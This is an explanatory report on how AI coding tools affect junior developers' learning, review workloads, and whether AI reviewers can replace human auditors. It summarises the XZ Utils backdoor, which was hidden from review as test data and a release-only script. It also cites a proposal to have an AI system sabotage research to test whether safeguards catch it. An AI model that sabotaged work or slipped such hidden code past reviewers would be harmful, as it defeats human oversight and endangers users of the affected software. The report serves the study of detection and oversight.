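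A company can protect its investment in a junior by keeping them on staff. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes contracts under which trainees would accept lower pay for an extended period after they qualify. These contracts would let people without savings pay for training, but they would also tie trainees to employers that might treat them badly or teach them little, and slow the movement of skilled people to the companies that need them most.

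Governments could share the cost instead. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wages when companies provide certified training, according to Garicano. Britain charges larger employers a levy of 0.5% of payroll, which they can spend on apprenticeships. A levy helps with Becker's problem because companies that poach trained staff also pay for training.

Such schemes can cost a lot per additional expert. In the earlier example where AI alone produces $250,000, a subsidy of about $45,000 would cover the company's shortfall and make training worthwhile. But if companies would have trained 80 of the country's 100 juniors anyway, and the government cannot tell which ones, it subsidizes all 100. It then pays $4.5 million a year to gain 20 people, or $225,000 each. That could still be worth the money if one of them prevented a serious security failure.

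Ide's model suggests subsidising training places under the best seniors rather than junior jobs in general. A simple hiring quota could fail because companies might fill it with juniors no senior has time to teach. Employers may also respond to a rule by changing the training itself. When American regulators limited junior hospital doctors to an average of 80 hours a week in 2003, some hospitals responded by making their training longer, Kellogg Insight reported. A subsidy for training auditors would need to pay for something an inspector can check, such as hours in which a named senior reviews a junior's work.

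Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits companies make by automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new tasks at the same rate. In their model, a general tax on AI could backfire by also discouraging managers from using AI to create work for beginners. The two uses are harder to separate in a software company than in the model, because one agent may replace a junior's work and help a senior design a new product on the same day.

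Acemoglu and colleagues' model leads to the most drastic policy. According to the MIT Stone Center, it would temporarily ban AI agents to rebuild shared knowledge, then permanently cap their accuracy. This would be a poor trade for auditing, because a deliberately weakened AI reviewer would miss flaws it could have caught, causing definite harm now to prevent a collapse that may never happen. A company could preserve much of juniors' practice by having them record their own findings before they see the AI's. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that sharing human knowledge more effectively always helps, which supports publishing audit results unless doing so would expose an unrepaired flaw.

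Universities could shorten the costly early stage of training by producing graduates who can already do more than AI alone. Kellogg Insight and Garicano both favour this, but four-year degrees would have to keep up with AI that improves every few months. Workplace training may adapt more easily. In Germany, where employers and public vocational schools train apprentices together, companies that already trained apprentices took on about 14% more new ones after sustained AI adoption. However, the data end in 2023, before coding agents were widely used, and adopting AI did not make other companies more likely to start training apprentices.

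## Experiments and interviews on learning to program with AI

Economists' models assume that certain kinds of work teach people skills. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving AI to some learners but not others, then examining everyone without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who had to learn a new tool, as programmers often do at work. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells the kind of assistant they studied.

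### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The tool was Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a database. All 52 programmers used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio.

They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered Trio's concepts, reading code, and debugging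 (finding and explaining errors).

According to Anthropic's summary, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.74, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer without the assistant would outscore one with it about 70% of the time.

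AI users finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to auditing. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts functions and waits for them, so fixing them plausibly taught programmers what the quiz later tested. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison between types of question, and the groups were small. Debugging is also only part of auditing, and a programmer could learn to fix Trio errors without learning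 to check who owns an invoice.

### Asking for answers or explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| What people asked the assistant to do | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Write code and explain it at the same time | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
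| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer a question or two, then write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Fix or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows, who used the assistant to understand the code, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%.

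People chose how to use the assistant, and that choice may reflect what they already knew, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who understands asynchronous programming can ask a precise question about Trio, while someone who is lost may only be able to paste in an error message. The better-prepared programmer would probably have scored higher anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. To show that explanations help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for them.

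### Later tests and coding agents

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI users scored 89% on the coding work, against 69% for the others, but only 41% on a quiz about what they remembered, against 53%. A gap that appears minutes after a lesson might close within days if programmers without AI forget what they learned, or if AI users pick up the rest the next time they need it. When the students were quizzed again 48 hours later, the gap was about the same.

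Shen and Tamkin's assistant was also less powerful than the tools many programmers now use. With a chat assistant, people have to phrase questions and fit the answers into their program. An agent leaves them less to do, so Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 54 computer science students at two American colleges. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One randomly chosen group used an AI agent that edited their code. The other group had a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow. They answered 12 questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts from it, and then added new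 features with only the restricted chatbot to help.

Agent users built better games but understood them much less (an effect size above 0.8). They were not much better at adding the new features, even though they started with better programs. Among agent users, students who already knew more about web programming did not build better games, but they understood their code better. A company that judges juniors by their finished work would therefore struggle to tell which of them were learning to audit code.

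Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through without looking, but even the careful group scored lower than the average chatbot user. At companies that now expect juniors to direct and review agents, juniors may learn less than they did by writing code. But the students had little reason to read the code closely, and a junior who is responsible for the code at work might read it more carefully and learn more.

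### Experiments that found no harm or a gain

Other experiments found no loss of programming skill. According to *It's Complicated* (2026), in an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, an AI code generator improved their work during practice but did not significantly change the correctness of their answers on tests immediately afterward or a week later. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined many programming studies and found that students who had used AI did significantly better only when they could keep using it during the test. On average, then, AI has not measurably improved students' own programming skill, though gains in some courses may have offset losses in others.

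The clearest learning gain comes from a study outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored about 63% on an immediate test, compared with 56% for the rest. A week later the scores were about 54% and 50%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the immediate test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain there, but nobody broke the rules during the later test.

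AI probably helped these students by doing some of their writing, which left them more time to read the material they were tested on. Programmers, however, get much of their practice from writing code.

Contractor and Reyes also gave everyone the same amount of time, and most students used all of it. Outside the laboratory, people often use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial learning platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and found that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI mainly lowered the exam scores of pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored just as well as them.

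This may explain part of the loss among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who were told to work as fast as they could. A company could avoid much of the damage by letting juniors use the time they save to understand the code. But most companies buy coding agents to get more work done, and a junior with a deadline has little reason to slow down.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

The best evidence that the design of the AI matters comes from high-school mathematics in Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another version of the tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints without revealing solutions, largely removed the harm, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI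 Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). Because the researchers assigned the tutors, this comparison avoids the problem of learners choosing how to use AI.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards using AI for help rather than for answers. Four raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the two that did not, *Less Stress, Better Scores, Same Learning* (Bassner and colleagues, 2026), involved programming and found that students learned no more from a specially built tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT.

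A larger trial, which covered other subjects as well as programming, had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes assistants that lecturers built for their own courses. One helped students debug Python by explaining the logic and errors, but would not write code that counted towards their grade.

Holding back answers can also annoy learners. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and Narne, 2026) randomly assigned 132 students in an introductory programming course to one of four AI teaching assistants. Students whose assistant saw all their work but replied with guiding questions were the least satisfied. Students who dislike a tutor can ask an ordinary chatbot to write the code instead.

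It may be more practical to teach learners to use ordinary AI well. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that a brief lesson led programming students to write prompts better suited to learning. A junior developer could keep that habit in a job where no teacher controls the tools, if the workload allowed it.

### Doctors and lawyers who already have the skill

The argument that today's experts can audit code for another twenty years assumes that they keep their skill while AI does more of their work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three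 months after.

Like auditing, colonoscopy is a search for faults that are easy to miss, and a doctor who gets used to AI pointing them out may look less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or only a habit of attention, which they might recover after a few weeks without AI.

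Experts can also learn from AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to judge the drafts and learn from them. If the same is true of programmers, AI could make today's experts better while doing little for their successors.

### What junior and senior developers say

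Interviews can show whether the habits that harm learning in experiments also occur in workplaces and on long projects. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience. The other eight, the "juniors", were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work, so they could describe university but not a first job.

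The senior engineers said AI let them do the minor fixes and routine coding they used to pass to juniors. The founder of a start-up had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no loss of output, although he had learned his trade through the same kind of routine work. An engineer at a large company said juniors there did much the same work as before, but with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work at large companies, but two employers are too few to tell.

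The students said they could now get good results without struggling, and some worried about what they were missing. One had seen only good examples and did not know what a bad one looked like, which is a serious gap for a future auditor. Another had tried to do assignments without AI but gave up when classmates who used it got nearly perfect marks. People may not keep good habits when grades or deadlines reward shortcuts.

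Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, found a similar problem developing over a semester. They used surveys and focus groups to study 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who worked in teams to design and build a web application. Some let AI make more and more decisions until they could no longer understand their own code, which made them depend on AI even more. Others regained control by having AI work in small steps that they could test, and by editing its plans before it wrote any code. Looser deadlines helped them do this, as did a lecture and a lab session on working with AI. The loss of judgement showed up only when students described the project in their own words, and not in their answers to multiple-choice survey questions, so a company that relies on tick-box surveys of its juniors could miss it.

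Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed junior engineers and also watched them work. Ten engineers with at most a year's experience had 30 minutes to repair an unfamiliar web application with the help of Cursor, a coding agent. The application froze without showing an error and contained three faults that senior engineers had chosen because finding them takes tacit knowledge. Five juniors fixed all three. The only one who fixed none had mainly asked about concepts and had been reluctant to let the agent make changes. People who asked only about concepts did well on the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but at work a junior who learned this way might look like the weakest member of the team.

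After the task, the juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. Five senior engineers then read the juniors' code and prompts. They objected when a junior kept asking the agent for another fix without reading the last one. In the interviews, one senior said that juniors now report a fault without suggesting a cause. Others were more hopeful because juniors can ask AI how a company's systems fit together, and can make mistakes and learn from them faster than before.

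The juniors took basic questions to AI partly because their seniors were busy, but they still needed people to explain why the company had built something in a particular way. Feng and colleagues suggest that seniors should routinely review a junior's important prompts along with the code. This would show seniors how the junior had reasoned, but it would add work for people who already have too much code to review.

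In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about learning and entering the job market. Most decided whether to use AI by considering whether they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not judge the answer. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on knowledge that juniors have to gain another way. The interviewees said employers increasingly want newcomers with critical judgement, but many felt AI was making their own learning shallower. They more readily saw dependence on AI in other people than in themselves.

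Senior people at AI companies have similar worries. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Many said that Claude let them take on work outside their speciality, but some feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise it. One occasionally solved a problem without Claude to maintain those skills. These are employees' impressions, and Anthropic did not test whether their skills had declined.

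### From one hour to ten years

Both interviews and experiments found that people can produce good work with AI without understanding it, and that they often know they don't understand it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent. However, most of the interview studies recruited people through personal contacts, and the interviewees had probably heard the public debate about AI and skill, which may have shaped their answers. Juniors also have little to compare their experience with, and one told Feng and colleagues that AI had been there for their whole career.

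None of this research follows a programmer from beginner to expert. A small loss of learning on each task could add up over ten years, or juniors could make up for it by completing more tasks. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%. The table applies that figure to the hypothetical country of 3,000 experts described earlier, where careers last forty years including training. It assumes that juniors also make 23% more changes, and that they become experts once they have learned as much as they would have in ten years of work without AI.

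| Learning from each change, compared with working without AI | Years to become an expert | Experts in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.1 | 3,200 |
| 81% | 10.0 | 3,000 |
| 75% | 10.8 | 2,900 |
| 50% | 16.3 | 2,400 |

If juniors learn at least 81% as much from each change, the extra changes make up for the loss. If they learn half as much, the country eventually loses a fifth of its experts, the same as if entry permanently fell by a fifth. The experiments cannot show which row is closest to reality, because quiz scores do not measure progress towards expertise.

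Skill may also not grow so steadily. If agents always do the hardest part of the work, some juniors may never become experts, no matter how many changes they make. Others may catch up quickly when they first have to repair a serious failure themselves.

A ten-year experiment could settle this in principle, but it would be very hard to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the sessions were designed to be short. Few companies would keep half of their junior programmers away from AI for a decade, and by the end the tools would be very different. GPT-4o is already far behind the agents that programmers use in late 2026.

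Companies could learn much sooner by giving their juniors, once a year, the planted-fault test described earlier. If they also gave some randomly chosen teams a few hours a week to work without AI, they could see within two or three years whether juniors on those teams were getting better at finding faults than other juniors.

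## How well human reviewers find faults in code

Researchers have long tested how well working programmers find faults planted in code, and most do badly. The same kind of test could track juniors' progress. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A long list of reported flaws may therefore come from a skilled reviewer or from one who flags too much, and someone else has to check the list to tell.

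### What one instruction changes

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a code change that contained two flaws. The change wrote personal information into an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups.

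| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One of the 33 reviewers (3%) found the data leak, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff about card numbers appearing in logs. Many of the other 32 could presumably have found it too, since nearly half of a similar group did when told to look for security problems. Adding a checklist to that instruction made no significant difference to finding either flaw, and neither did years of professional experience. Habitually considering security when writing code, spending longer on the review and having fewer interruptions all helped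 reviewers find the data leak.

Among reviewers who had no special instructions, those who missed the leak mostly said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code, while those who missed the password flaw more often said they lacked the knowledge. Instructions can direct reviewers' attention but cannot supply the knowledge that MD5 is unsafe. One reviewer who had a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

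### Experience and security knowledge

Reviewers may behave differently when they believe an AI wrote the code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at those passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not count how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

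Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing detection in *From Preventive to Reactive*. They interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI agent. Although they had just discussed security, none of the 14 mentioned it in their first request to the agent, and only two caught flaws that the task description had not pointed out. One of the two, an engineer with two years' experience, saw that the agent's code let any user edit anyone else's profile, the same kind of fault as in the invoice function. The other, with three years' experience, simply asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

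Bappy and colleagues concluded that knowing about security and habitually asking about it mattered more than seniority. However, nobody in the study had more than five years' experience, so it compared beginners with slightly more experienced people.

A larger experiment found some benefit from experience, though it tested writing code rather than reviewing it. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers, including freelancers, to build part of a website with user accounts and told them to pay attention to security. Some used Google's Gemini and others used no AI. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5 for security. The average was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version, but these differences could be due to chance.

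Developers with more years of programming scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. Those who reported some security experience scored no better than the rest, though this measure was crude because a single course counted as much as a job in security. More than nine in ten of the working programs, written with or without AI, were open to forged requests, in which another website acts in a logged-in user's name.

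In the hypothetical country described earlier, anyone with ten years' training counted as an expert, but many people with ten years' experience would miss the code flaws in these experiments. Counting experienced programmers would therefore overstate how many people can audit code. Teaching security to mid-career programmers could add auditors sooner than recruiting more students would.

Long experience probably matters more in real audits than in these experiments, because every participant worked on unfamiliar code. None had the knowledge, gained from years with the same system, that would lead a reviewer to remember the accountant who pays bills for three subsidiaries. A company needs people with that knowledge and people who know how attackers think, and these may be different people.

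### The growing load on each reviewer

Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests on GitHub in June 2026, according to the company's figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Reviewers are under pressure mainly because there are so many more changes. Individual changes have not clearly grown. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only negligible differences between agents' and people's pull requests in the number of files changed and comments received.

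Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured code output and human review in about 2,100 open-source projects, most of them run by AI developers. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

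With 2.8 times as much code and around 40% as many comments on each line, human reviewers write roughly as many comments per contributor as before. Fixed reviewing time would explain this, but cleaner code could also need fewer comments, and AI reviewers may now be making the minor ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x" target for output. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The study reports that changes per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. If that applies to the same period, then for every 100 changes before the target there were 180 afterwards. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 122, and the number that no person reviewed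 rose about fivefold, from 11 to 58.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers had to undo 1.4 times as many changes as before, but the total number of changes rose faster. This is reassuring about faults that visibly break something. Developers don't undo changes that seem to work, though, so this count leaves out unnoticed flaws like the one in the invoice function, which can stay hidden for years.

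AI review tools have not necessarily reduced people's workload. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reported much larger figures. Between its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI use, it reported that the median time code changes spent in review rose by 441.5%, and that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Other differences between the two periods could have contributed, and Faros AI benefits when managers worry about review, so the repository data are a better guide.

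### Changes that nobody reads closely

Studies disagree about whether people are reading agents' code more or less than they used to. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset had no review at all, and that other AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for changes written by people.

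That improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agents' changes, only the developer who had asked for the change examined the code, compared with 21.5% of human changes. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Excluding that developer is better for auditing, because someone who wrote an ambiguous request is likely to read the result with their original interpretation in mind.

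Reviewers can also become less careful as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human code in the same projects fell. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were usually right. But a reviewer who is used to approving good changes is poorly prepared to catch a rare harmful one, such as a change that exposes customers' invoices.

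Agarwal and colleagues think this result conflicts with their own, but both can be true. Projects may now ensure that someone reviews each change, but that person may review it less closely.

Such trends will become harder to follow. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for its new tool Delta. Its developers instead review changes during their conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes this way, none of which would appear in a study of pull requests.

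### Senior sign-off

Some companies require a senior engineer to approve AI-written code. According to Jost and colleagues, Amazon brought in senior engineers after an outage to deal with problems from AI-assisted changes. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues recommended a stricter rule, that a person must write any code that touches security and a lead engineer must review it.

Sign-off rules make a named person answerable, which can improve attention. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But a senior reviewer may lack the relevant knowledge, and the rules take time from the people who have the least to spare.

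Suppose two senior engineers must approve the work of eight colleagues, who each submit five changes a week. At 30 minutes per change, approval takes each senior 10 hours a week. If agents double the number of changes, it takes each senior 20 hours, and they must either give up other work or read faster. Requiring approval only for the riskiest fifth of changes would reduce this to four hours. But someone would have to identify those changes, and a risky change can look routine, such as a request to show customers their invoices.

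Close reading of code is already becoming rare at the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether approval still reflects understanding. An independent expert would pick a finished piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on that work.

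A few such audits could reveal a widespread problem. If the people responsible fail to understand a share *p* of a company's projects, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits expose at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If *p* is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits, each of which needs an auditor as skilled as the people being questioned. No company has tried this yet, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would judge the answers.

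### What programmers write about review

For the rest of their study, Agarwal and colleagues collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They randomly sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, used an AI model to label the arguments in them, and then worked out by hand how the arguments fit together. Because they sampled documents, their results cannot show what share of programmers hold a view. Some of the texts advertise review tools, and AI may have written others.

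Programmers most often complain that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim. They also describe two problems that more time would not fully solve. AI-written code looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious because many have learned to associate untidy code with mistakes. And when a reviewer wants to know why the code works a particular way, there may be no author who had a reason for writing it that way.

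Other programmers report that AI has made them better reviewers. Some treat an agent's code like the work of an overconfident junior developer and work through every line. Some let AI tools catch the small mistakes and spend their own time on the design. Programmers disagree most about leaving review entirely to AI. Some say it catches real faults, while others say it gives false confidence.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce most of these arguments to how skilled reviewers are and how deeply they read, which affect each other. A reviewer who skims learns little about the system, which makes the next change harder to judge and skimming more tempting. Less careful comments also teach juniors less. If this is right, today's heavy workload could reduce the number of future experts even if the number of people entering software careers recovered. The researchers present this as a theory for others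 to test.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The most famous recent catch, a backdoor in XZ Utils, did not come from code review. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and without pay. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and released two containing the backdoor in February and March 2024. On affected machines, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

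Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, came across the XZ backdoor while measuring the database's speed on a test version of Linux. He noticed that SSH was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on failed login attempts, and that logging in took about half a second longer than usual. He recorded where SSH was spending the time and traced it to XZ's compression library. He then remembered an odd memory warning from his automated tests a few weeks earlier. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release and before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

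Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, but he knew how long a login should take, how to find out what a running program is doing, and that SSH had little reason to spend time in a compression library. Many programmers could have learned the techniques, but few would have cared enough about a half-second delay to investigate it.

Ordinary code review would probably have missed the backdoor. The attacker disguised the harmful code as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where people review changes.

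People cite the case both as proof that open software gets enough scrutiny and as proof that it doesn't. We would know of one backdoor if attackers had planted one and engineers catch them all, but also if attackers had planted twenty and engineers catch one in twenty. Telling which is true requires knowing how many there were to find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to measure the detection rate inside AI companies by telling an AI system to sabotage research and checking whether the company's safeguards detect it.

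The case does show one way the number of experts matters. Nobody had assigned Freund to audit XZ. The more people who understand software at that depth, whatever their job, the better the chance that one of them stumbles on the next backdoor. A smaller profession would have fewer of these accidental auditors, and companies would not notice the loss because no auditing job would be left unfilled.

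### Numbers, time and attention

Braz and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of what limits detection in routine review today. Suppose 100 changes each contain a data leak like the one in their experiment, and one reviewer's chance of missing a leak doesn't depend on whether a second reviewer misses it.

| Arrangement | Leaks found |
|---|---|
| One reviewer per change, no special instructions | 3 |
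| Two reviewers per change, no special instructions | 6 |
| One reviewer per change, told to look for security problems | 46 |
| The same, but with time to read only half of the changes | 23 |
| Two reviewers per change, both told to look for security problems | 71 |

Doubling the number of reviewers finds three more leaks, while directing the existing reviewers' attention to security finds 43 more. Real gains would be smaller, because a reminder that appears on every change soon stops working, and a reviewer who concentrates on security may overlook other faults. *SeRe* (2026) summarises a study by Thompson and Wagner that found a similar pattern in 3,126 real open-source projects. Projects with thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

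Attention is therefore the main limit on finding faults at present, probably in large part because reviewers lack time now that they have far more code to read. The number of experts matters more once reviewers have time and know what to look for. Even then, more than half of the reviewers in the experiment missed the data leak, and about four in ten missed the weak password protection, most often because they did not know that MD5 was unsafe.

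## How far AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs can replace human auditors

The main objection to the worry about auditing is that AI reviewers may audit code better than people do. If so, society could manage with fewer human experts, and falling entry into software careers would do little harm. AI reviewers don't run short of time as people do, and any recent model can explain why MD5 is unsafe. Several discoveries in 2026 also support the objection.

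### Flaws that human experts had missed

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP during audits using OpenAI and Google models, and that its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. The flaws could have let attackers take over a server without logging in. According to Popular AI's own *PHP2Shell* (2026), they had survived for years in publicly readable code, and AI later helped test the fixes.

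HAWK had also passed two years of review by human experts. It is a method for digital signatures, which prove that data is authentic, and was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Leiden University acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its larger keys remain impractical to break.

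The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly helped Claude organise its work. Sceptics can fairly say the AI did the part that used to require an expert.

AI also does well at finding more ordinary flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could spot security flaws in code they had written themselves. When told to look for security problems, the models recognised 70 of 89 provably vulnerable programs, or 79%. With the same instruction, 46% to 61% of Braz and colleagues' human reviewers found each planted flaw. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different flaws. In addition, all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

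### Detection rates and false alarms

A fairer test includes correct code as well as wrong code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. At high effort, a setting that makes the model work longer, Claude accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%).

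About one in six agent-written Django changes that pass the standard tests fails the stricter ones. With Claude's error rates, 1,000 such changes would turn out like this:

| | Correct changes | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 833 | 167 |
| Accepted by the AI reviewer | 785 | 76 |
| Rejected by the AI reviewer | 48 | 91 |

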